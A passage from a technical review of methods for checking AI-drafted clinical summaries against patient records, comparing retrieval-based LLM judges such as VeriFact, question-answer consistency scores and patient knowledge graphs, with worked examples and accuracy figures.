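Each fact also needs a date and a note type. Without dates, a judge can't tell whether a drug was stopped before or after it was ordered. Clinicians also copy old text into new notes, and a mistake corrected on Tuesday remains in Monday's note. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which checks summaries differently, objects to *VeriFact*'s approach because the record itself can be noisy, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge this. *VeriFact* treats everything in the record as true, and its prompt gives the judge no rule for choosing between conflicting entries. A "supported" verdict that rests on an outdated note is a typical sign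 of this problem.

*VeriFact* can then run the search in three ways. Dense search compares meanings, using the lists of numbers described earlier. Hybrid search also compares the words themselves, which helps with drug names and abbreviations. The third option adds a reranker, a model that processes the sentence together with each candidate fact and reorders the candidates. Processing pairs is slower than comparing lists of numbers, so the reranker reorders only a shortlist and can't recover a fact that the first search left out.

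The designer also has to decide how many facts to pass to the judge and how far back to search. Chung and colleagues tried 5, 10, 25 and 50 facts, from the current admission alone or from the whole record. Copied text is a problem here too, because ten versions of one line can count as ten facts. *VeriFact* removes exact duplicates, but not copies that differ by one word.

If the search misses the evidence for a true sentence, the judge raises a false alarm, which a clinician will at least notice. The judge may also let a false sentence through unnoticed because the search missed the evidence against it.

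Finally, the judge receives the sentence and the facts. *VeriFact* uses Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the same model that wrote the drafts. The judge is prompted to check first whether the facts address the statement at all and then whether they fully support it. It then gives one of the three verdicts that the clinicians also used, with a short reason.

The prompt includes three worked examples. In one, the record lists allergies to latex and the antibiotic cefazolin, and the right answer for a claimed penicillin allergy is Not Addressed. In another, a very weak heartbeat on an ultrasound supports "severe cardiac disease", so the judge is supposed to use medical knowledge. The remaining example wrongly describes a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.8% as normal, when the usual threshold for diabetes is 6.5%. The verdict that this patient's diabetes is not "poorly controlled"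 is still reasonable, but a judge might learn the wrong threshold from the example.

*VeriFact* produces a final score sheet with the share of statements under each verdict and the reasons for the verdicts, which make errors easier to trace. If a reason mentions evidence unrelated to the sentence, the search probably failed. If the verdict is wrong even though the right evidence is there, the judge made the error.

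### S2 and S3

S2 should be easy to check. A search for "The patient takes aspirin 325 mg" matches "aspirin 81 mg" on both wording and meaning, and the judge labels the sentence Not Supported because the doses differ. The judge could still make a mistake if the record also mentioned a single 325 mg dose in the emergency department. It would then have evidence for both doses, and would need to use the dates and distinguish a single dose from a regular prescription.

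For S3 the outcome depends on which facts arrive.

| Facts the judge receives | Likely verdict on S3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin order, day 1 | Supported | An active order suggests that the patient received the drug, and nothing contradicts it |
| "Anticoagulation held", day 3 | Not Supported | Warfarin is an anticoagulant, so somebody interrupted it |
| Both, with dates | Not Supported | The interruption came after the order and during the stay |
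| Both, without dates | Uncertain | The interruption might have come before the order |

The first row is the dangerous one, and similarity search makes it fairly likely. The query contains the word "warfarin", so the order ranks high, as would any other mention of the drug, such as a list of home medications or a pharmacist's note. There is room for only five facts, so passages confirming that the patient was on warfarin could easily fill all five places and leave out the day-3 note.

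A very strict judge might still reject S3, since an order on day 1 doesn't show that the drug continued "throughout the stay". *VeriFact*'s prompt requires full support, which makes this more likely. But a judge that strict would also reject many true sentences, including S1, because the record has a diagnosis of pneumonia but no explicit treatment. A better remedy is to widen the search, for example by also looking for "anticoagulant", "held" and "stopped" whenever a sentence claims that a drug continued.

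### How retrieval depth changes *VeriFact*'s results

Chung and colleagues ran every combination of their settings and compared the verdicts with the clinicians' majority labels. The table shows some of the results for model-written hospital courses when the search covered the whole record.

| Unit and search method | 5 facts | 10 facts | 25 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, dense search | 64.5% | 76.8% | 86.6% | 91.2% |
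| Sentences, reranked | 72.8% | 82.7% | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| Sentences, reranked, in date order | 70.4% | 83.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Claims, dense search | 65.4% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
| Claims, reranked | 70.5% | 76.4% | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Claims, reranked, in date order | 70.9% | 77.3% | 85.3% | 88.8% |

The number of retrieved facts matters most. Going from 5 to 50 raises agreement by about 20 percentage points with the same judge and prompt. Most statements in these drafts are true, so most of the extra disagreement at 5 facts must be false alarms on true statements whose evidence the search missed. The figures are much less informative about cases like S3, because errors are so rare here that a system could miss many of them and lose only a few points.

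Reranking helps most when few facts are kept. For sentences, it adds 8 points at 5 facts but only 1.5 at 50, presumably because a long list will contain the right fact even if it ranks low. Agreement on claims was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts and to time information. This holds for sentences, but for claims the dated, chronological layout did better than the undated layout sorted by relevance, by 2.8 points with reranking and by 4.4 with dense search, where the confidence intervals don't overlap. This may be because a sentence from a note often indicates time, while an extracted claim may have lost that information.

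Searching earlier admissions as well as the current one also helped, by about 5 points for claims in the best configuration. Sentences did better than claims, but the comparison somewhat favors sentences. *VeriFact* checks sentences against sentences and claims against claims, and a sentence holds about 2.2 times as much information as a claim, so 50 sentences give the judge far more evidence than 50 claims.

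### Is 92.7% as good as a clinician?

*VeriFact*'s best result for sentences was 92.7% agreement with a majority vote of clinicians, which is more reliable than any one voter. Agreement between pairs of clinicians was 84.7%. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that *VeriFact* exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but the two percentages measure different things, because each clinician was compared with another clinician rather than with the majority vote.

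The clinicians' figure can be converted. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. Each split therefore lowers agreement with the majority by half as much as it lowers agreement between pairs. If P is the agreement between pairs, and three-way splits are rare, then

Average clinician's agreement with the majority ≈ (1 + P) / 2

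This puts *VeriFact* roughly level with the average clinician on sentences (92.7% against about 92.4%) and more than five points behind on claims (88.8% against about 94.3%). The conversion somewhat overstates the clinicians' figures, since each clinician's own vote helps to form the majority. *VeriFact*'s figures are also favourable, because they come from the best of 72 configurations, chosen on the same data used to report the results. Matching a clinician would still be a very good result, because fatigue doesn't affect an automated system.

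Overall agreement can also be high when detection is poor. In the earlier worked example, *VeriFact* accepted 27 of 30 claims. If those verdicts are right, a checker that accepted all 30 would score 90% without finding a single error. The results by verdict partly support this concern. *VeriFact* recognises supported statements well but tends to answer Not Supported where clinicians would answer Not Addressed. In the configuration that Chung and colleagues examined most closely, it labelled no sentence in the model-written texts Not Addressed.

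The best agreement on hospital courses written by clinicians was only 66.8% for sentences and 64.9% for claims. Merging the two negative verdicts raised these figures to 78.5% and 79.2%. Those texts contain information missing from the notes. Chung and colleagues point out that the same thing would happen when a clinician edits a model's draft and adds what the patient said at the bedside, so it seems sensible to run the check before the clinician edits the draft.

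According to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), agreement in the journal version of the study reached 93.2%. The half-point gain is well within the margin of error of the earlier figure. The journal version also tried other judges, and the data that Chung and colleagues released in August 2026 include verdicts from nine open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, across 54 configurations. The release doesn't compare the judges' scores, but it contains the labels and verdicts needed to do so. It also includes the exact facts each judge received, so a researcher could separate judging errors from retrieval errors.

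### Retrieval from long records

*VeriFact*'s test records were short. The median patient had 25 notes averaging 375 words, or about 9,000 words in all, which a current model could read at once. Real records are often much longer. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 patients at Stanford who had a median of 400 notes each.

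The BRIE benchmark has 508 questions of the kind a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. A language model wrote the questions and answers from facts in the patient's earlier notes, and physicians checked them. The benchmark is "living" because the same software can produce new questions from new records. A new set of 1,000 questions from 2026 admissions was about as hard as the original.

The researchers tested nine models. Each received the record in five ways: as many recent notes as would fit, a shorter selection of recent notes, passages from a keyword search, passages from a dense search, or whatever the model found by running its own searches. The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, left out about a fifth of the facts.

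Dense search matched or outperformed supplying the recent notes, while using 69% fewer tokens. Keyword search was less reliable. The dense search result is mildly encouraging for S3, since a keyword search for "warfarin" could never return "anticoagulation held". Letting the model search for itself did not improve on dense search, though its search tool also used keywords.

When the answer drew on several parts of the record, recall fell by an average of 0.13 with dense search and 0.20 when the model did its own searching. In one case a model listed a patient's attacks of pancreatitis from 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions. Questions about how a disease progressed were harder than questions about scans or tests. When the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back, recall dropped by 0.16 to 0.25 for the systems that read only recent notes, but showed no significant drop for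 the search-based systems.

BRIE measures question answering, so its figures don't directly measure missed errors. A fact may be absent from an answer because the search missed it or because the model treated it as unimportant. Some questions also have several good answers, and scoring against the closest one raised recall by 0.12. Checking a sentence is easier than answering a question in that the sentence specifies what to look for, but harder in that the entry that refutes it may look nothing like it.

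In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts that the models did include in their answers. If the same holds for sentence checking, a judge will seldom invent evidence but will often have to decide without some of it. Missing evidence is most likely to affect sentences that summarise a long course of events, like S3.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

Even with the right evidence, the judge can be wrong. In some studies, language models have agreed well with clinicians when rating a summary's overall quality or looking for a fact somebody has already named, but both tasks are easier than finding an error that could be anywhere. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of patient records. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it took 22 seconds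 per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of language models reproduced physicians' judgements about whether summaries contained particular facts.

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, directly tested how well LLM judges detect hallucinations and found that they did poorly. Six models summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan. Groups of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each of the 180 summaries, including a yes or no for whether it contained anything absent from the source. Six open models of 21 to 33 billion parameters then rated the same summaries.

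On hallucinations, agreement between judge and radiologists was 0.37 to 0.55 by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. This is worse than it looks. For two sets of ratings, which is apparently what the researchers compared,

W = (1 + r) / 2

where r is the rank correlation between them. Unrelated ratings would therefore score 0.5, and the judges did about as well as guessing. The true picture may be somewhat better, because yes-or-no ratings produce many ties, and these lower W unless the calculation corrects for them. The radiologists' own ratings are a little odd as well. They found hallucinations in 60% to 90% of each model's summaries, with the highest rate for the model they rated best on relevance and coherence. Some of them may have read the scale backwards.

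The individual cases are easier to interpret. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which the record never mentioned, and the judge did not flag this. Another correctly reported a chest X-ray from April 2025, but the judge flagged it as missing from the record. A third described a squamous cell carcinoma of the lung as non-small-cell lung cancer, the broader group that includes it. The judge flagged that too, apparently because it failed to match the two terms.

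The judges in this study had the whole source text, 2,000 to 4,600 words, so their mistakes didn't come from a failed search. Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to look for hallucinations at all. Their evidence doesn't support advice that broad, because it comes from medium-sized models working in Russian and compressed to run on two consumer graphics cards. The one judge with extra training in Russian did better than its parent model on overall quality ratings, but no better on hallucinations. Each judge also had to give one verdict on a whole summary, whereas *VeriFact*'s judge takes one statement at a time with the relevant facts beside it. This probably accounts for some of the difference in results.

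## Asking the same questions of the note and of the record

An LLM judge makes one decision about a whole sentence. Question-answer consistency splits that decision into smaller ones, so a clinician can see which detail differs between the note and the record. The method comes from research on news summaries and needs considerable changes to work on patient records.

### How QAGS works

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS to score how well a news summary matches its article. If the summary is accurate, the same question should get similar answers from both texts. For an article X and a summary Y, the score is an expected similarity:

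Score = E over Q ~ p(Q | Y) of D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) )

Here p(Q | Y) is the probability that someone would ask question Q about the summary. The next two terms are the probabilities of each answer A given the article and given the summary, and D measures how similar these two distributions are. E is the average over all possible questions, weighted by their probability.

Nobody can average over every possible question, so QAGS approximates the score in six steps:

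1. Software picks ten named entities and noun phrases from the summary, such as "six matches", to serve as answers.
2. A language model trained on questions about CNN articles writes ten candidate questions for each answer.
3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and any that a question-answering model can't answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable.
4. The question-answering model answers each question from the article and again from the summary. It can only copy a stretch of text or return "no answer".
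5. Software compares each pair of answers by token-level F1, which measures shared words.
6. The final score is the average over all the questions.

Token-level F1 is the F1 score from detector evaluation, applied to words:

Token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in first answer + words in second answer)

In one example, a summary credits the rugby player Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the article credits Joel Moon. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore gets a different name from each text and an F1 of 0. A question about the number of matches gets "six matches" from both texts and an F1 of 1.

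### Results on news summaries

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge every sentence of 474 model-written summaries from two news datasets. QAGS scores correlated with the human judgements at 0.545 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.175 on XSUM, whose summaries are one sentence long and rephrase the article more. The best of the older measures, which mostly count shared words and phrases, reached 0.297 and 0.132. QAGS was a clear advance in 2020, but a correlation of 0.175 accounts for only 3% of the variation in the human scores. The workers also agreed with each other less on XSUM, which limits how well any measure could do there.

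The researchers also varied the number of questions.

| Questions per summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.579 | 0.177 |

More questions helped on CNN/DailyMail, presumably because one wrong answer has less effect on an average over more questions. They made little difference on XSUM, where a one-sentence summary contains few facts to ask about and many of the questions were rewordings of each other. A detector that checks clinical notes sentence by sentence also has few facts to ask about at a time, as QAGS did on XSUM, so asking 50 questions about S2 (aspirin 325 mg) would achieve little.

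Wang and colleagues then read 400 questions from XSUM with their answers. The model answered wrongly from the summary in 1.75% of cases and from the article in 32.5%. In another 8%, both answers were right but shared too few words to count as a match. For instance, when asked where some mummified birds were found, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from one text and "ancient Egypt" from the other. Current models answer far more reliably, but finding an answer is still harder in a long text than in a short one, and a patient's record is much longer than a news article.

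### Successors and rivals

*Just ClozE!* (2022) lists several measures built on the same idea, including FEQA, QuestEval and QUALS, which saves time by generating questions and answers together. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) built *QAFactEval* by testing each component separately and assembling the best combination. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%. QAFactEval scored 77.8% across six news datasets, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment model, which estimates directly whether the source supports a sentence. Adding an entailment score to QAFactEval and tuning the combination on labelled summaries raised the result to 79.5%.

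In component tests on the validation data, the full system scored 77.5%. Using a smaller answering model lowered the score slightly, to 77.0%, while asking only about named entities lowered it to 66.4%. Comparing answers by shared words instead of with a trained model gave 71.7%, which was worse than ignoring the answers' content and checking only whether the source contained an answer (73.3%).

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested the method's supposed advantage of showing where an error is, using summaries in which people had marked the incorrect words. QAFactEval and QuestEval were worse at locating errors than a crude rule that marks any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the source.

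The main reason is that the questions repeat errors from the summary. One summary correctly mentions a collection of matchbox labels but includes an unsupported claim that the collecting has gone on for 15 years. A question meant to check the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't answer that question, so the method marks the correct words "matchbox labels" as an error. In one set of inaccurate summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained such unsupported material.

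Shorter questions inherit less but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has several right answers if the article mentions several places. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, and no length located errors better than the automatic questions did. Picking the best question for each phrase in hindsight helped, but that requires knowing where the errors are. They recommend entailment models instead, arguing that a question long enough to be unambiguous contains nearly the whole sentence, so answering it is much like checking whether the source supports the sentence.

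Their objection is weaker for a detector that only has to flag sentences. If a question repeats an error from the sentence it checks, that sentence should be flagged anyway. However, QAGS generates its questions from the whole summary, so an invented detail in one sentence can end up in a question about another, correct sentence. A sentence-level version should avoid this by generating questions from one sentence at a time, though it then has to resolve what words like "it" and "this" refer to.

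*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) compared question-answering measures with LLM judges on plain-language summaries of medical research. Its own measure also looks up textbook passages when a sentence adds an explanation that isn't in the research abstract. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen inaccurate one, where 0.5 is chance.

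| Method | PlainFact (errors written by GPT-4o) | FareBio (model-written summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.661 |
| QAFactEval | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| QuestEval | 0.701 | 0.864 |

GPT-4o did best on PlainFact, but this was an easy test because GPT-4o had also written the errors and had altered every sentence of the inaccurate summaries. The order of the methods almost reversed on FareBio, but that dataset has only 33 inaccurate texts, so the confidence intervals are too wide to rank the methods. You and Guo also doubt some of its labels. These results give no good reason to expect question-answer consistency to beat a strong LLM judge.

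### What has to change for a patient's record

The QAGS answering model reads the whole article. A patient's record is usually too long for such a small model, so each question needs its own search. A question may make a slightly better query than the sentence it came from because it leaves out the disputed figure, as in "What dose of aspirin does the patient take?" But S3 (warfarin throughout the stay) is as hard as it is in retrieval judging, because the search can still miss the day-3 note.

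The extra steps also require more computation, a drawback that Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) noted for news summarization in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. For a hospital course of 18 sentences with five questions each, question-answer consistency needs 90 searches, 180 answers and 90 comparisons, while retrieval judging needs 18 searches and 18 verdicts.

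A record may also hold many correct answers to one question. A patient has dozens of blood pressure readings, and a drug's dose may change twice in a week. The question therefore needs a date or other detail to identify the right entry, but each added detail may be wrong.

QAGS produces an average score for a whole summary, but a detector that flags individual sentences needs a score for each one and a threshold below which it raises a flag. Fabbri and colleagues chose their thresholds using labelled validation data. A hospital would need its own labelled sentences, with a realistic share of errors. Working sentence by sentence seems to suit the method. In You and Guo's test, PlainQAFact's AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.847 when it processed each summary as a whole.

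The detector also has to treat "no answer" as a finding. If the record gives a different answer from the note, it contradicts the sentence, and if it gives none, the sentence is unsupported. Fabbri and colleagues gave unanswerable questions a score of 0. When they used the model's best guess instead, balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1%.

Finally, word overlap is a poor way to compare clinical answers, as these invented pairs show.

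| Answer from the note | Answer from the record | Same meaning? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 mg | 81 mg | No | 0.50 |
| history of diabetes | no history of diabetes | No | 0.86 |
| hypertension | HTN | Yes | 0 |
| twice daily | BID | Yes | 0 |
| 1 g | 1000 mg | Yes | 0 |

Both conflicting pairs score higher than all three matching pairs, so no threshold could separate them correctly. A language model can make the comparison instead, and there is good evidence that this works. In *EHRNoteQA*, Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and three clinicians mark 270 model answers to questions about discharge summaries as right or wrong. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.88 between GPT-4 and each clinician, and 0.81 to 0.90 among the clinicians.

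### S2, S4 and S5

The table shows questions that a generator might write about three of the draft sentences, with the likely answers.

| Sentence | Question | Note | Record | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | What dose of aspirin does the patient take? | 325 mg | 81 mg | 0.50 |
| S2 | Who takes aspirin 325 mg? | the patient | No answer | 0 |
| S4 | What procedure did the patient undergo? | appendectomy | No answer | 0 |
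| S4 | Who underwent an appendectomy? | the patient | the patient | 1 |
| S5 | What did the patient have? | severe chest pain | chest pain | 0.80 |
| S5 | How severe was the chest pain? | severe | No answer | 0 |

The first question about S2 works well as long as a language model compares the answers. The second question includes the wrong dose from S2. The detector still flags S2, but for a confusing reason, since the answer in dispute appears to be "the patient".

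For S4, asking the first question of the record correctly returns no appendectomy. If the patient had undergone another procedure, the answer would be that procedure, and the detector would report a contradiction when the appendectomy is only unsupported. The second question presupposes the appendectomy. A reliable model would return "no answer", but a less reliable one may answer "the patient", since the record concerns only one person. That answer would match the one from the note, even though the appendectomy never took place.

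Only a question about severity isolates the unsupported word "severe" in S5. QAGS would treat "severe chest pain" as a single answer, and most of it matches the record's "chest pain". The record also lists pneumonia, which is an equally good answer to "What did the patient have?" and would suggest a contradiction. Verb errors, such as "continued" in S3, are even harder to catch when the generator builds questions around names and noun phrases. Kamoi and colleagues found that about 26% of the wrong words in their summaries lay outside such phrases.

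A current language model prompted to cover every detail could write better questions, such as "Was the chest pain severe?" and "Did warfarin continue throughout the stay?" But these questions restate the draft's statements, and answering them is the same task as retrieval judging.

### How answering errors add up

Each added question is another chance for a wrong answer to cause a false alarm, just as each added claim is in a claim-based checker. Suppose a detector generates five questions about each sentence, and each answer from the record has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If the detector flags a sentence on any mismatch, it wrongly flags 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of correct sentences.

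Averaging reduces the false alarms but hides real errors. If one of five answers gives the wrong dose and the other four match, the average is 0.8. With token F1 it is 0.9, because "325 mg" and "81 mg" share a word. If each comparison scores 0 or 1, flagging only sentences that average below 0.8 requires at least two mismatches. The table compares the two rules, assuming that a wrong answer to the dose question hides the error.

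| Rule | Correct sentences flagged | Sentences with one wrong dose flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any mismatch | 23% | 96% |
| At least two mismatches | 2% | 18% |

The first rule is clearly better for patient safety, but when errors are rare, most of its alarms are false. If 20 of 1,000 sentences each contain one wrong dose, the detector catches 19 of them and raises about 220 false alarms, a precision of 8%. Lowering the answering error to 1.7% would cut the false alarms to about 80 and raise precision to roughly 20%.

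Asking fewer questions also reduces false alarms. S2 needs only one or two questions. For a typical model-written sentence, asking one question per claim would reduce the false-alarm rate from 23% to between 14% and 19%.

### How reliable the answers are

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide a good check on this arithmetic in *EHRNote-ChatQA*. They tested 24 models on series of questions about the discharge summaries of 967 patients, with an average of 8.3 content questions per patient. Medical experts reviewed every question and answer. The table compares the share of patients for whom a model got everything right with the share we would expect if its errors were independent.

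| Model | Questions answered correctly | All correct, if errors were independent | All correct, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 87% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9% | 84% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.9% | 70% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% | 37% | 43.9% |

Errors cluster a little, so the formula slightly overstates the share of patients with at least one mistake, but it is close for the better models. GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of questions correctly and still made at least one mistake for one patient in eight.

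Newer models probably do better, but the test was also easier than checking a draft. The models chose from five options and read at most five discharge summaries per patient. Averaged over all 24 models, accuracy was 8.9 percentage points lower with five summaries than with one. Every question also had a correct answer among the options, so the benchmark doesn't measure how reliably a model recognises that the record contains no answer. The method needs that ability for sentences like S4. Kim and colleagues also asked the models which sections of the record supported each answer, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 88.4%. A clinician following up a mismatch would therefore sometimes look in the wrong section.

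Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) found in *Give me Some Hard Questions* that language models tend to write questions that reuse the source text's words, which makes the answers easy to find there. For a radiology report mentioning "free air", a model might ask about the "assessment of air", whereas a doctor would ask about a perforated bowel. In a consistency check, questions that reuse the note's words are easy to answer from the note but may be hard to answer from a record that uses different terms.

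### Use on patient records

Published tests of question-answer consistency on patient records appear to be rare. PlainQAFact is similar, but it checks summaries of research, and a textbook can't show what dose a particular patient takes. Ye and colleagues built a version for patient records as one of the two baselines for *CuraView*. This baseline generates questions from each sentence, answers them from the text of the record and scores how well those answers agree with the answers from the sentence. They ran it with Qwen3-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, on the same test sentences as their own system.

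The baseline caught 85% of the hallucinations, but only about half of its flags were correct, as expected if it flags a sentence on any mismatch. Ye and colleagues don't specify the flagging rule, the number of questions per sentence or how the baseline handles unanswerable questions, so the false alarms could come from the method itself or from settings that are easy to improve.

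## Organising the patient's record as a graph

Retrieval judging and question-answer consistency both search the record as text, so both can miss the day-3 note that refutes S3 (warfarin throughout the stay). A patient graph links related entries in advance, so they should be easy to find even if they come from different tables and share no words with the sentence. However, converting the record into a graph is an extra step that can introduce errors.

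### How GraphRAG works

Ye and colleagues built their graphs with GraphRAG, an open-source method from Microsoft. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages fetched by a search. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed GraphRAG for questions that no single passage can answer, such as what the main themes of a large collection are. It prepares the documents in five steps:

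1. Software cuts them into chunks, of 600 tokens (about 450 words) in the original tests.
2. A language model lists the important entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each.
3. Software merges entities that have exactly the same name, and the model condenses their descriptions into one.
4. The Leiden algorithm, which finds groups of closely linked entities, divides the graph into "communities" and then into smaller communities within those.
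5. The model writes a summary of each community.

A global search answers a question from the community summaries. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries, rates how helpful each answer is, and combines the best ones. A local search starts from the entities most similar to the question and collects whatever the graph links to them. Edge and colleagues tested only global search and left local methods to future work. Checking a sentence about aspirin needs a local search, and *CuraView* uses one.

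Their results therefore provide little evidence about fact-checking, and even for global questions the graph may not have helped much. On two collections of at least a million tokens, a language model judged the global methods' answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons. But one of these methods used no graph and applied the same process of partial answers directly to the source text. On news articles, answers contained an average of 25.2 claims with ordinary retrieval, 31.6 to 34.2 with the graph, and 32.9 with the source text. The graph and source-text results did not differ significantly. Covering the whole collection seems to have mattered more than arranging it as a graph, although the graph's top-level summaries used 97% fewer tokens than the source text.

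### A graph for each patient

Ye and colleagues build a separate graph for each patient, with nine types of entity and ten types of relation.

| Entity type | Average per patient | Example | Matching relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.0 | The patient | None |
| Diagnosis | 3.2 | Pneumonia | Has diagnosis |
| Medication | 5.7 | Aspirin | Prescribed |
| Lab test | 2.8 | Complete blood count | Tested by |
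| Lab result | 6.5 | Glucose 96 | Result of |
| Vital sign | 4.1 | Blood pressure 120/80 | Has vital sign |
| Symptom | 2.3 | Chest pain | Shows |
| Procedure | 1.8 | ECG | Underwent |
| Department | 1.0 | Emergency | Treated in |

The remaining two relations are "indicates" and "contraindicated with". The averages add up to about 28 entities, which is very few for a hospital stay.

The source of some entities is also unclear. The dataset has six sources: diagnosis codes, the full discharge text, the sections that competition entrants had to write, emergency department stays, radiology reports and triage data. None of these is a table of prescriptions or lab results, so the drugs and results in the graph presumably come from free text, most likely the discharge text. That text normally includes the hospital course written by the clinician. If the graph draws on that section, it may contain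 the original versions of the sentences that the generator rewrote. Finding the errors would then be easier than in practice, where no correct version exists.

GraphRAG's standard prompts worked badly on patient records. From one patient's record, they produced 240 entities in seven disconnected parts, including three entities for the patient and 35 for lab tests. A search that follows links can't cross from one part to another. Ye and colleagues rewrote the prompts to group lab measurements into standard panels, allow only one patient entity, and give each concept a single name, so that "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" became one entity. With the same record, the new prompts produced 58 entities in one connected graph, with six lab tests and no duplicates, and processing took 42 seconds instead of 171.

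They also report that entity accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, but not who judged accuracy or by what standard. If the percentages apply to this patient's graph, the number of accurate entities fell from about 101 to about 53. Some of the loss is harmless, since the old graph contained duplicates and listed every blood measurement separately. But accuracy measures only whether the entities in the graph are right. The share of the record's facts that made it into the graph matters just as much to a checker, and nobody reports it.

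### From a sentence to a verdict

For each sentence, *CuraView* retrieves the 20 most similar entities and their direct neighbours, then passes their attributes, relations and community summaries to the judge. Because the graphs average only 28 entities, this hardly narrows the evidence. The prompts also link every diagnosis, drug and test directly to the patient, so if the patient entity is among the 20, its neighbours include nearly everything else. Unless the software limits the amount of text, the judge then effectively reads a digest of the whole graph. This may work well, but little of that success would come from following relations from one fact to the next.

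The judge works in four steps:

1. It compares the key information in the sentence and the evidence, and writes out its reasoning.
2. It decides whether the sentence is a hallucination.
3. If so, it chooses one of the seven error types.
4. It assigns an evidence grade from E1 to E4.

Software then rejects any output whose grade doesn't fit the verdict, as described earlier. It also applies two rules to the reasoning:

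- For E3 (no support), the reasoning must explain why the sentence is a problem even though nothing contradicts it.
- For E4 (contradiction), the reasoning must cite the conflicting entry.

If the output breaks a rule, the judge runs again, up to three times. After that, the software keeps the last result and logs the problem. The rules make a verdict easier for a clinician to review, but they don't ensure that the cited entry is true, so an E4 verdict based on a wrong entry can satisfy all of them.

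### How extraction errors become false evidence

The judge treats the graph as the record, so it also treats any mistake made in building the graph as evidence. All the examples below except the first are invented.

| Extraction error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The graph has no entry for intravenous fluids | A true sentence about the fluids gets E3 |
| Wrong relation | The mother's diabetes becomes the patient's diagnosis | A false sentence that the patient has diabetes passes as E1 |
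| Lost negation | "X-ray rules out pneumonia" becomes a diagnosis of pneumonia | A true sentence that the patient had no pneumonia gets E4 |
| Bad merger | A daily 81 mg aspirin and a single 325 mg dose become one entity | S2 (aspirin 325 mg) may pass |

In the first error, from Ye and colleagues' test, the detector flagged a correct sentence saying that a patient had received fluids for dehydration. The discharge instructions implied this treatment, but the procedure records didn't list it.

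Text-based checkers can also extract facts wrongly, as *VeriFact* did with the echocardiogram and the eye infection. But clinicians repeat themselves, so a text search will often return a correct copy alongside a bad one, while a graph without duplicates has only one copy. Errors also accumulate when a verdict relies on several entries. If each entity has a 91% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three entities in a chain are right only 75% of the time (0.91³). This excludes errors in the relations, for which Ye and colleagues give no figure. Storing a link from each entity to its original text would let the judge or the clinician check it.

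Absence is also hard to record, because none of the ten relations means "does not have". In another of Ye and colleagues' examples, a rewritten sentence states that the patient once had a heart attack, and the detector grades it E4, citing "Cardiac history: No records". An explicit statement that the patient has no cardiac history, like the one in the original sentence, would justify E4. If the entry only means that the search found nothing, the grade should be E3.

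### What the graph adds, and S3

The best argument for a graph is that it joins facts from different parts of the record. Ye and colleagues note that checking a sentence about a drug may require the patient's allergies, a record that the drug was stopped, or an abnormal lab result, all stored in separate tables. With a graph, the judge can cite the entries behind its verdict. In one test sentence, the generator changed pneumonia to tuberculosis and azithromycin to clarithromycin. The detector caught both errors and cited the pneumonia diagnosis code and the azithromycin entry, which a clinician could confirm in seconds.

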